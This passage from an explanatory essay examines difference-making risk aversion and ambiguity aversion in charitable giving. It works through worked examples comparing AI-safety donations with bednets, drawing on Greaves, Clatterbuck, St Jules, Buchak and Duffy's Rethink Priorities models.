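Evie might say instead that she ignores tiny probabilities. But extinction itself may be quite likely, and only her chance of preventing it is tiny, so she would have to apply this policy to the difference she herself makes too. Greaves and colleagues note that doing so leads to very similar problems.

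Mustafa, who also has $1,000, is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks bednets do slightly more good on average, but gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If the charities' outcomes are independent, splitting the money reduces his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Suppose $1,000 adds 11 units of good if bednets work and 10 if deworming works, and half the money does half as much.

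| Gift | Expected difference | REU of the difference with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| All to bednets | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| All to deworming | 5 | 2.5 |
| Half to each | 5.25 | 3.25 |

Mustafa should split the money if he is risk-averse about the difference he himself makes. If he is risk-averse about how well the world goes overall, Tarsney's results imply that giving everything to bednets would be better, given enough background uncertainty.

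### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) argue that neither donor's caution expresses pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. They don't claim that difference-making risk aversion is always wrong, since benevolence may not be the whole of morality. But many people who have this attitude believe they are being benevolent.

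Their case against an individual donor uses a fair coin and an example called "swap and sweeten." The table gives the version from the talk, where x is a small positive amount.

| Option | Total good if heads | Total good if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 + x | 20 + x | x | 20 + x |

Option B stochastically dominates option A. If we swap A's two outcomes, so that heads leads to 10 and tails to 20, the world still has an even chance of each total. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore be indifferent to the swap. Adding x to both outcomes then turns the swapped option into B, which is an improvement whichever way the coin lands.

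But a donor who is risk-averse about their own difference may choose A, which adds 10 for certain, while B might add almost nothing. Suppose the donor values a difference at its square root. Then A is worth √10 = 3.16, and B is worth

½ × √x + ½ × √(20 + x).

If x is 1, B is worth only 2.79. The donor values the two options equally at x = 2.5, where B is worth (1.58 + 4.74) / 2 = 3.16, and prefers A, the worse option, whenever x is below 2.5. With r(p) = p² in place of the square root, B is worth x + 0.25 × 20, and the donor prefers A whenever x is below 5.

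The 2022 version of the paper adds x only to B's outcome on tails. This makes the limit 20 with the square-root function, although a footnote gives it as 2.5.

If the coin lands heads, B is worse than A, with a total of only 10 + x rather than 20. Difference-making risk aversion never leads a single donor to choose an option that is worse in every state of the world. But before the coin lands, a totalist has no reason to care which side brings the higher total. The donor's preference for A depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing, which doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

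### Two cautious donors

Greaves and colleagues' other argument is about groups. Rio and Renzo can each fund a project called Safe or one called Risky. Safe saves two lives but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves four lives or none, with equal probability. A single coin flip decides both Risky projects in opposite ways, so if both men fund Risky, exactly one project will succeed. The table shows the total good.

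| | Rio funds Safe | Rio funds Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo funds Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo funds Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

If each man applies r(p) = p² to the difference he makes himself, he values Risky at 0.25 × 4 = 1 and Safe at 2 − x, so both choose Safe whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.5, together they save the equivalent of 3 lives, but they would have been certain to save 4 if both had chosen Risky.

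Renzo and Rio can't solve the problem by talking to each other. Whatever Renzo does, Rio's own difference is 2 − x with Safe and an even chance of 4 or 0 with Risky, so he still prefers Safe. Suppose instead that both men apply r(p) = p² to the total, and that x is again 0.5. If Rio knows that Renzo will fund Risky, funding Risky too would make the total 4 for certain. Funding Safe would give an even chance of 1.5 or 5.5, which Rio values at only 2.5. They might still both choose Safe if each expected the other to, but talking to each other would be enough to prevent that.

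People who are plainly benevolent can also fail to coordinate. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues therefore define strong collective defeat so that it leaves out failures of this kind. It occurs when people agree about the probabilities, but every stable combination of their choices is worse than some other combination: at least as bad in every state of the world, and worse in some. A combination is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if nobody would want to change their choice given what the others are doing. Their argument has two premises:

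- Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat.
- Difference-making risk aversion can lead to it.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion is not truly benevolent. The case of Rio and Renzo establishes the second premise. To support the first, they prove that strong collective defeat can't happen to expected-utility maximizers who share values and probabilities. They all rank combinations of choices the same way, so none has a reason to depart from the best combination. The same reasoning covers people who all apply the same risk function to total welfare.

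But it doesn't cover people who care about the world and differ in how risk-averse they are. Greaves and colleagues raise an example against their own argument, in which Hong is risk-averse about the number of lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. The next table fills in their example with small amounts of 1. Where the table gives two numbers, a fair coin decides between them.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
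|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 | 49 or 149 |

With r(p) = p², Hong prefers B whatever Liu does, by 98 to 75 or by 74 to 51. Liu also prefers B whatever Hong does, by 101 to 100 or by 99 to 98. So both choose B and save one fewer life than if both had chosen A, whichever way the coin lands.

Greaves and colleagues suggest two replies. One is that benevolence may require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, such as neutrality, in which case Hong or Liu isn't truly benevolent. The other is to change the definition to exclude failures that result from different attitudes to risk, as it already does for different beliefs. The first reply would also count against risk aversion about the world, because people's attitudes to it differ. The second makes the definition look designed to produce the conclusion. Swap and sweeten is the better argument,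 since it involves only one person and doesn't depend on what a group could have done together.

### The wish for a meaningful life

Many people remain reluctant to risk making no difference after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suspect that these people want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, whereas one who gives the same amount to AI safety and turns out to have changed nothing may feel that the sacrifice was wasted.

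Someone who isn't a strict consequentialist can consider this wish legitimate. We don't normally think people must give up all their own projects to make the world as good as possible, and a donor could openly divide their money between doing good and doing something they can be proud of. The health gift might then be a reasonable way to spend the second part.

Greaves and colleagues doubt that the wish for a meaningful life can justify this aversion in someone who thinks a meaningful life is a benevolent one. If the donor learns that their caution conflicts with benevolence, it seems incoherent for them to think that acting on it adds that kind of meaning. They contrast this donor with Jim, who in Bernard Williams's example can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Jim's reluctance comes from a moral consideration that competes with benevolence. The cautious donor usually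 has no such consideration in mind and came to care about making a difference as a way of being benevolent.

This objection doesn't apply to a donor who values making a difference for its own sake. But that donor can't justify choosing the health gift over the safety gift by appealing to total welfare.

### Caution as a rule of thumb

Hayley Clatterbuck explored two further defenses of difference-making risk aversion in a 2024 post for WIT, the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities. According to the first, it is a practical method for people whose real aim is the best possible world. A donor can estimate how much welfare a gift of bednets will add but has no idea how much the world will contain afterward. Similarly, a person who wants everyone to do well may achieve more by looking after their own family, whose needs they know best.

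Ignorance of the total is a good reason to think in terms of differences, but not to be risk-averse about them. A risk-neutral totalist doesn't need to know the total either, since the option with the highest expected difference also has the highest expected total. The defense therefore needs evidence that risk aversion about the difference one makes leads to better results than risk neutrality.

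Clatterbuck is cautious about claiming this, because ignoring the rest of the world discards information that a risk-averse person needs. A gambler who must repay $1,000 by tomorrow should play safe with $950 in hand and take long shots with $100. A gambler who looks only at what each bet adds cannot tell these situations apart. Clatterbuck's answer to whether the method promotes the overall good is "probably 'not always, maybe not very often.'"

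Donors might at least avoid dominated options by using the method selectively. If the value of the rest of the world is independent of what a gift achieves, and has some lowest possible level, an option can't be dominated by one with a worse worst case. Clatterbuck thinks that, for this reason, people who prefer bednets to reducing existential risk probably aren't choosing a dominated option. But if the value of the rest of the world has no lowest level, and there is enough uncertainty about it, the safety gift dominates the health gift despite having a worse worst case. Clatterbuck acknowledges Tarsney's result but suggests that someone might object to letting uncertainty about unrelated matters decide the choice.

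The post also gives a possible argument against every kind of risk aversion. Donors who ignore the rest of the world may choose dominated options, but those who take it into account should behave almost like expected-value maximizers, because the rest of the world is so large compared with anything one donor can do. The claim about size is weaker for extinction than for ordinary gifts, because the 10¹⁶ lives that depend on survival may not be small compared with the uncertainty about everything else.

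### Whether making a difference is good in itself

Clatterbuck's second defense is that making a difference may have moral value of its own, in which case it makes sense to secure that value. The value doesn't have to be selfish. Suppose Jane, a major donor, moves millions of dollars from programs against child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects can feel anything. Other people may object that her money will almost certainly do nothing, without being worried about the meaning of Jane's life or their own.

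Ordinary moral judgments also depend partly on what people actually cause. Sam and Pam both drive home drunk, with the same chance of killing someone. A child runs in front of Pam's car and dies, while Sam gets home safely. Most people judge Pam more harshly, although Sam would also have killed the child in her place. They may also give more credit to someone who saves a life than to someone who tried with the same chance of success and failed.

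A commenter on the post challenged this view with the case of someone who pushes a paramedic aside to save the patient themselves, though less competently. Clatterbuck replied that what matters might be that somebody makes the difference, no matter who. That reply avoids the objection, but it also gives donors less reason to care whether their own gift is the one that succeeds.

A third suggestion is that improvement is valuable in itself. Tim's life starts badly and gets steadily better, while Jim's starts happily and ends in misery. Many people think Tim has the better life even if both contain the same total happiness. A totalist can't accept the equivalent claim about the world, since the order in which welfare occurs doesn't affect the sum. The suggestion also confuses improvement over time with the difference a donor makes, which is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.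 Preventing extinction, for example, may make an enormous difference without making the world any better than it was the day before.

Clatterbuck points out that a project might lower the chance of a catastrophe without being the thing that prevents one. If lowering the chance counts as success, and the donor is sure that the safety gift does this, the gift is certain to make a difference worth about 10,000 lives. Risk aversion then gives no reason to prefer the health gift. By contrast, money spent on insects doesn't raise the chance of a good outcome at all if the insects can't feel anything.

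### Trouble with doing nothing as the baseline

Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is well defined. For a donor, it might mean leaving the money in the bank. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to something like difference-making risk aversion but thinks a consequentialist can't justify giving "doing nothing" a special role. If only consequences matter, it should be irrelevant whether we describe a choice as an action or an omission.

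The baseline also creates a bias toward inaction, because almost any act can have remote and unpredictable effects. Suppose the health gift has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of indirectly causing extinction and an equal chance of indirectly preventing it. These cancel in expected value, and the probability of survival doesn't change, so a totalist who is risk-averse about the world still values the gift at 1 life. But a donor who applies r(p) = p² to their own difference weights the harm at about twice its probability and gives the benefit almost no weight. The gift is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the donor should do nothing.

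St Jules adds that the baseline favors existing plans. Imagine that someone else is about to make the safety gift, and our cautious donor could persuade them to make the health gift instead. Doing nothing now means letting the safety gift go ahead. Persuasion would add one life but would have a 10⁻¹² chance of losing 10¹⁶. Under r(p) = p² it is worth

1 − 2 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = −19,999 lives.

So a donor who would never fund AI safety with money from the bank should strongly oppose moving anyone else's money away from AI safety. The donor should be just as opposed to redirecting their own money if a standing order already sends it there. It is hard to see why a totalist's priorities should depend on whether a standing order is already in place.

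### Revised ways of measuring a difference

St Jules proposes several revisions. One takes the value of acting compared with doing nothing and subtracts the value of doing nothing compared with acting. For r(p) = p², this removes the risk aversion completely, because the penalty for spread is the same in both comparisons and cancels, leaving twice the expected value.

Another approach is to use an S-shaped value function, which gives less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses. A donor who uses one no longer has an overwhelming fear of backfiring, and will usually favor causes with more reliable results. But an S-shaped function doesn't prevent violations of stochastic dominance. With the arctangent function, which St Jules uses as an example, option A in swap and sweeten is worth 1.47 and option B is worth 1.15 when x is 1.

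Sorting solves that problem. We list the possible totals of each option from worst to best and compare the lists position by position, ignoring which state of the world each total belongs to. In swap and sweeten, doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 + x and 20 + x. A exceeds doing nothing by 10 in each position and B exceeds it by 10 + x, so B wins. But St Jules notes that a donor's verdict may now depend on the welfare of beings nobody can affect, and that the comparison no longer describes the difference the donor would make in any actual state of the world.

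A more radical revision drops the baseline and compares every option with every other. The table below applies these methods to the two gifts, using r(p) = p² except in the row for the S-shaped function. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Safety gift | Health gift | Preferred gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from doing nothing | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Health |
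| Difference measured in both directions | about 20,000 | 2 | Safety |
| S-shaped function (arctangent) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.79 | Health |
| Sorted outcomes, no background uncertainty | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Health |
| Each gift compared with the other | about −1 | −19,999 | Safety |

In the last row, a donor who chooses the safety gift over the health gift almost certainly sacrifices one life, while a donor who chooses the health gift risks sacrificing 10¹⁶. A risk-averse donor weights that larger loss at about twice its probability.

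Some of these comparisons favor long shots even more than expected value does. St Jules considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, which have equal expected value. Suppose the value of a difference d is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, a standard concave function that falls more and more steeply as losses grow. The long shot is then worth about −1.7 relative to the sure option, while the sure option is worth a negative number with more than 434,000 digits relative to the long shot. If we add up such comparisons, the long shot comes out far ahead. St Jules expects, but does not prove, that every increasing concave function would give this result when these are the only two options.

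Most methods without a fixed baseline have the drawback that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. St Jules also considers comparing each option with a random choice among all of them, the choice we would make if we didn't know which option was which. But then the answer depends on how we count the options, for example whether pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right are one option or two. Greaves and colleagues report that a purely pairwise version of difference-making risk aversion leads to cycles, in which a person prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

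Together, these proposals don't provide a stable case for choosing health over AI safety. The two methods in the table that treat gains and losses alike, and so give doing nothing no advantage over the safety gift, both favor safety. The S-shaped function favors health because it caps how much any number of lives can matter, which few totalists would accept.

### Whether pooling solves the problem

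Rio and Renzo would have avoided their mistake if they had cared about the difference they made together. Two Risky projects add 4 lives for certain, so the pair would have chosen them over two Safe ones. Mustafa could also stop splitting his donation if he cared about the difference he and other donors made together. If enough other people already fund bednets, the group is diversified even when he gives everything to one charity.

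Clatterbuck notes that people who are risk-averse about the difference a wider community makes have more room to make risky bets. The effect on the two gifts is large. Suppose many donors can each afford one gift, their reductions in extinction risk add up, and they apply r(p) = p² to the difference they make together.

| Number of gifts | Chance that safety gifts prevent extinction | Value if all go to safety | Value if all go to health |
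|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 10⁻⁴ | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻³ | 10 billion | 1 billion |

Safety becomes the better use of the pool once it contains more than 100 million gifts. At $4,000 each, that is $400 billion, more than any group of donors is likely to raise. But with the larger reduction in risk implied by Greaves and MacAskill's figures, 62,500 gifts, or $250 million, are enough. Donors who join a group that has already spent money on safety can also count that spending as part of the joint difference. On the same figures, once the group has spent $125 million on safety, another $4,000 raises the value of its joint difference more if it goes to safety too.

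Pooling matters for health charities too. A $100 gift for bednets has roughly a 2.5% chance of saving a life, which a lone donor with r(p) = p² would value at 0.0006 lives. Forty such donors would value their gifts at a total of 0.025 lives if they judged each gift separately, but at about 0.48 lives if they judged the gifts as a group and the results were independent. Most people who give to health charities for reliable results must already be thinking about what the charity achieves with everyone's money. A donor who thinks this way about health charities should do the same for AI safety.

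However, the attitude itself does not determine who belongs to the group. Greaves and colleagues ask why Rio and Renzo should count only each other rather than everyone whose choices affect the outcome. They expect extending the group to lead back toward ordinary benevolence.

Extending the group to include everyone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the group would still compare its choices with doing nothing. Suppose it could eliminate the whole 10% risk of extinction in the example. Under r(p) = p², it would value the difference it makes at 0.1² × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁴ lives. A totalist who applied the same risk function to total welfare would value the change at (1 − 0.9²) × 10¹⁶, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵, which is 19 times as much. The group would also make the mistake in swap and sweeten, since that example needs only one decision-maker and a group that acts together is one. It would choose option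 A even though option B gives the world a better chance of reaching higher totals.

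## Aversion to unknown probabilities

Donors who prefer global health to AI safety sometimes argue that trials have measured how many deaths bednets prevent, whereas the probabilities in the case for AI safety are guesses. Their concern is ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, rather than the spread of possible outcomes. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities.

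### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also contains 100 red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You choose an urn, draw a ball at random, and win $100 if it has the color you bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whichever color they bet on.

Expected utility can't explain a preference for the first urn on both bets. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the second urn is below 0.5. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the chance of black is below 0.5, but the two chances have to add up to 1. REU leads to the same contradiction, because r(p) is below r(0.5) only if p is below 0.5. The preference in Ellsberg's example is therefore distinct from risk aversion, and a person can have either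 attitude without the other.

One common model replaces the single probability with a set of probability functions, each of which the evidence allows. The alpha-maxmin rule works out an option's expected value under every function in the set, then mixes the lowest and the highest:

α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value.

A person is ambiguity-averse if α is above 0.5. (Buchak attaches α to the highest value instead, so her α of 0.25 is 0.75 here.) If the evidence allows the second urn to be anywhere from 40% to 60% black, a bet on either color has an expected value between $40 and $60. With α = 0.75, that bet is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $45, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn. Someone who is averse to both risk and ambiguity can apply the same rule to REUs.

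Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion irrational. They describe this view as fairly widespread, though they cite philosophers who defend ambiguity aversion. A coin toss shows one difficulty with it. If you let a coin decide which color to bet on, your chance of winning from the second urn is 50% whatever the urn contains, so the plan is worth $50. Once the coin has landed, the bet is worth only $45, whichever color came up, and you would pay almost $5 to switch urns. You could avoid this by sticking to the plan, as a resolute REU maximizer would, but then you would have to keep a bet that now looks worse than the alternative.

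### What nobody knows about AI safety grants

In the case for AI safety, both the risk of extinction and what a grant achieves are ambiguous. Greaves and MacAskill cite two collections of estimates of the risk, which run from about 1% to 50%. Greaves and colleagues point out that experiments and feedback can't guide AI safety work as they guide health programs.

Ambiguity-averse donors won't necessarily reject a gift because they don't know how much good it does. In the example of the two gifts, suppose the safety gift lowers the risk of extinction by anything from 0 to 2 × 10⁻¹². It then saves between 0 and 20,000 lives in expectation. A donor with α = 0.75 values this at 5,000 lives, compared with 1 for the health gift. Only a donor with α above 0.99995 would prefer the health gift.

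A chance of doing harm matters far more. If the safety gift could do anywhere from raising the risk by 10⁻¹² to lowering it by 3 × 10⁻¹², the expected difference ranges from −10,000 to 30,000 lives. The midpoint is still 10,000, but a donor with α = 0.75 now values the safety gift at 0 and chooses the health gift.

### One's own effect and the world's prospects

These calculations concern ambiguity in the difference the donor makes. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, and they illustrate this with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball from the second urn is red. You can now add a $100 bet on black, from either urn. Betting on black in the second urn guarantees you $100 in total, because the ball must be red or black. Betting on the first urn leaves you with an expected total between $90 and $110, which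 is worth $95 if α is 0.75. But if you look only at what the new bet adds, the first urn seems better, because a bet on it is worth $50 and a bet on the second is worth $45.

Greaves and colleagues make the same point with a political example, in which Catalina can build relationships with two parties before an election that either might win. She will be able to improve the nation's welfare in proportion to her influence with the winner. She should befriend both parties if she wants to be sure of how much good she will do, but if she dislikes ambiguity in the nation's welfare, she should concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse.

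For AI safety, the two attitudes can have opposite effects. Suppose the risk of extinction is between 1% and 50%, and the safety gift removes one part in 10¹¹ of that risk. If the risk is 10%, this is the reduction of 10⁻¹² assumed earlier. The table shows the gift's value in lives.

| Weight on the worst case (α) | Averse to ambiguity in one's own difference | Averse to ambiguity about the world |
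|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,500 | 25,500 |
| 0.75 | 13,250 | 37,750 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

A donor who worries about their own effect gives extra weight to the possibility that the risk is small, since the gift would then achieve little. If the donor worries instead about how the world fares, they give extra weight to the possibility that the risk is large. The gift reduces the risk most in that case, so it also slightly narrows the range of prospects the world faces.

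Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that work on extinction risk increases ambiguity about the world. Whether it does depends on what else is unknown. Suppose the share of the risk that the gift removes could be anything from 0 to 2 parts in 10¹¹, and the evidence allows every combination of share and risk level. The worst case for the world is then a 50% risk and a gift that removes none of it. With α = 0.75, the value of the gift to the donor who cares about the world falls from 37,750 lives to 500. If the share could be anything from −1 to 3 parts in 10¹¹, the worst case is a 50% risk that the gift slightly increases, and the gift's value is −36,750 lives. So caring about the world keeps ambiguity aversion from counting against AI safety only if we have some reason to think the grants would help where the risk is greatest.

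### Buchak on ambiguity and giving

Buchak's results on splitting donations also depend on how unknown probabilities are related. Suppose each $100 given to a charity does 1 unit of good, or 2 if the theory behind its work is correct. The chance that charity A's theory is correct lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving A $200 has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5, which is worth 2.75 when α = 0.75. If charity B relies on the opposite theory, a higher chance for one charity means a lower chance for the other, and splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. If B's chance has the same range but is unrelated to A's, the expected value of splitting is again between 2.5 and 3.5, so splitting has no advantage.

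This assumes that nothing else in the world is ambiguous. If many other donors already support A, or if B's work offsets some existing ambiguity, an ambiguity-averse donor may do better by giving everything to B.

Ambiguity also changes Buchak's comparison of existential insurance, a steady program and an existential lottery ticket. The insurance and the lottery ticket each shift probability by a central estimate of 0.01, but the true shift could be larger or smaller. The table uses Buchak's utilities, a range of 0 to 0.02 for the shift, and starting probabilities of 0.1 for both the bad and the good event. The third column applies r(p) = p² at the central estimate.

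| Program | Averse to ambiguity only (α = 0.75) | Averse to risk only | Averse to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 0.50 | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| Steady increase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Someone who is averse only to ambiguity prefers the steady program and is indifferent between the other two, because expected utility does not depend on whether a program improves bad outcomes or good ones. For someone who is also risk-averse, the lottery ticket is never best, and the choice between the steady program and insurance depends on which aversion is stronger. In this example, insurance is better if α is below about 0.73. It is also better at α = 0.75, by 1.36 to 1.00, if the range narrows to 0.005–0.015.

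So, as Buchak concludes, only ambiguity aversion can make the steady program preferable to the other two. But this comparison assumes that the starting probability of disaster is known. If that probability is also ambiguous, insurance can reduce the ambiguity, as the safety gift does in the first of the two cases above.

### Two donors and two urns

Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes, like aversion to risk about it, can leave a group worse off than necessary. In their example, Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of Ellsberg's urns, and someone then draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10 + x with the unknown one.

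If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. They can therefore save 10 + x lives for certain by both choosing the unknown urn. But suppose x is 0.5 and the unknown urn is between 40% and 60% black. Bussaba values her own bet on it at

α × 4.2 + (1 − α) × 6.3,

which is less than the known urn's 5 if α is above 0.62. Rochana's calculation is the same, so both choose the known urn and save 10 lives instead of 10.5. Neither has a reason to switch, whatever the other does.

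If both were averse to ambiguity in the total, they could solve the problem by talking to each other. Once Rochana had settled on the unknown urn, Bussaba could guarantee an expected total of 10.5 lives by choosing it too. If she chose the known urn instead, the expected total could be anywhere between 9.2 and 11.3, which she would value at about 9.7 if α is 0.75.

Greaves and colleagues have no counterpart to "swap and sweeten" here. If one option stochastically dominates another under every probability function in the set, the alpha-maxmin rule always ranks it higher, even when the donor looks only at the difference they make. Their case against this attitude therefore relies on what happens in groups, which makes it weaker than their case against difference-making risk aversion.

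However, St Jules notes that some objections to treating "doing nothing" as the baseline also apply to ambiguity. If the safety gift might backfire as described above, a donor with α = 0.75 prefers to give their own money to the health gift. But persuading someone else to switch from the safety gift to the health gift makes a difference of between −29,999 and 10,001 lives, which the donor values at −19,999. So the donor should not persuade the other person to switch.

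### The long-run effects of saving lives

The argument from ambiguity also assumes that we know what health spending does. We have good evidence about how it affects malaria deaths over the next few years, but a totalist must also count its effects on population, economic growth, politics and the environment for as long as they last. Greaves and colleagues remark that, once these effects are counted, programs chosen for their near-term benefits are no less ambiguous than work to reduce extinction risk, and plausibly more so.

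Even a very small amount of this ambiguity can make the health gift unattractive. Suppose the gift might indirectly raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to 10⁻¹⁵, a thousandth of the safety gift's intended effect. Its expected difference then ranges from −9 to 11 lives, and a donor with α = 0.75 values the gift at −4 lives. This donor should do nothing if the gift might change the risk by more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in either direction.

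*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, adapted from Mogensen. A donor can fund malaria nets, which do 10 units of good for a child, or a Make-A-Wish Foundation treat, which does 1 unit of good for a seriously ill child. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor funds the treat, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if they fund nets, because saving lives may increase the population. The treat's expected value is 6, and the nets' is between −60 and 15. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, anyone with α above 0.12 should fund the treat.

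Kollin and colleagues' numbers are illustrative, but a donor who rejects AI safety because its effects are ambiguous needs a reason to ignore the ambiguous effects of bednets.

### Setting aside what we can't predict

Kollin and colleagues offer such a reason without mixing best and worst cases. On their account of the orthodox view, one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability function in the set, and higher under some. Neither nets nor the treat is better by this test, so a donor may choose either.

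Kollin and colleagues propose an alternative called bracketing, which sets aside the beneficiaries for whom we can't tell which option is better and decides by the effects on everyone else. In the example, the donor ignores the future, and nets are better by 10 to 1. They argue that bracketing favors near-term causes in general, because we can often tell what would help people now but not what would help people in the far future. They acknowledge that bracketing can rank options in a cycle, so that each is worse than another. They respond with rules for sequences of choices that prevent a donor from giving up value without gaining anything in return.

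This conclusion depends on our being unable to tell whether AI safety work helps future people, which Greaves and MacAskill deny. They don't think a reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which the work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They are more confident that such a function would be unreasonable as a best guess.

Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They argue that even if we know extinction would be bad, we may not know which actions make it less likely. They cite Friederich's work on how precautions can backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

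There may also be important possibilities that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force without considering the benefits of science. They think expected value can account for such ignorance by including a catch-all possibility for everything we have missed. Kollin and colleagues reply that we have no principled way to assign that possibility a probability, so our estimates should be very imprecise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, likewise argues that we can't compare the expected values of altruistic strategies once we consider the possibilities we are unaware of.

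Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that even someone with no evidence about a claim shouldn't spread their confidence over the whole range from 0 to 1, partly because in some cases they could then never learn from experience. But a much narrower range can still leave the two gifts incomparable. They are incomparable if the set of probability functions includes one on which the safety gift does no good and another on which it works as intended. The dispute is therefore about whether we have enough evidence to exclude the first function. Greaves and MacAskill think we do, but they offer mainly their own judgment in support.

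Even a donor who sets aside the far future might choose AI safety, because an AI catastrophe could also kill people who are alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, $100 spent on AI safety lowers that chance by 10⁻¹². If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, that saves 0.008 lives on average, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. If the chance were 5%, and $1 billion still removed 1% of the risk, $100 would save 0.4 lives on average, 16 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

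## What models comparing causes have found

The example of the two gifts uses invented numbers and covers one attitude to risk at a time. Real donors choose among charities whose effects are uncertain in several ways at once. In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities made the first detailed attempt to build the competing theories of risk aversion into cost-effectiveness models of such charities. Her study was part of CURVE, a series of reports on whether maximizing expected value favors work on existential risk over everything else, and on what the alternatives to it would recommend.

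### Duffy's projects and models

Duffy compared projects in three areas. In global health, she chose the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and a campaign for road safety laws that had about a 24% chance of succeeding. In animal welfare, she chose campaigns to persuade companies to stop keeping hens in cages, a program to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia in the water where shrimp live. She measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy human life, and adjusted the figures for animals to account for their chance of being sentient and their capacity for welfare.

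The two existential-risk projects were hypothetical. The "risky" one had a larger expected effect than the "conservative" one, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to raise the chance of a catastrophe. Duffy modeled each project twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

To represent risk aversion about the world, she applied REU to eight possible states, defined by whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

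To model difference-making risk aversion, Duffy and Hayley Clatterbuck applied the same formula to the change a donation makes. Duffy also tried weighted-linear utility, which weights outcomes by their size instead of their rank. In both models, an existential-risk project does good only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Another model, which Duffy called "expected difference made," counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a benefit. Since nobody knows how large the reduction is, she calculated the expected benefit under many assumptions and gave extra weight to the lowest results, which makes this a model of ambiguity aversion. She also applied ambiguity aversion to the REU results for the world.

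### The results

The table gives Duffy's main results after corrections in November 2023. Each score is a power of ten, so a score of 3 means 1,000 units of risk-weighted benefit per $1,000 spent. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. For example, −5.3 means a loss of about 200,000 units. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

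| Project | Expected value | REU of the world | REU of the world, ambiguity-averse | REU of one's own difference | Weighted-linear utility | Expected difference, less ambiguity-averse | Expected difference, more ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, 10,000–100,000 years | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.4 | 3.7 | −5.1 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, 10,000–100,000 years | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
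| Risky existential-risk project, 100–1,000 years | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, 100–1,000 years | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
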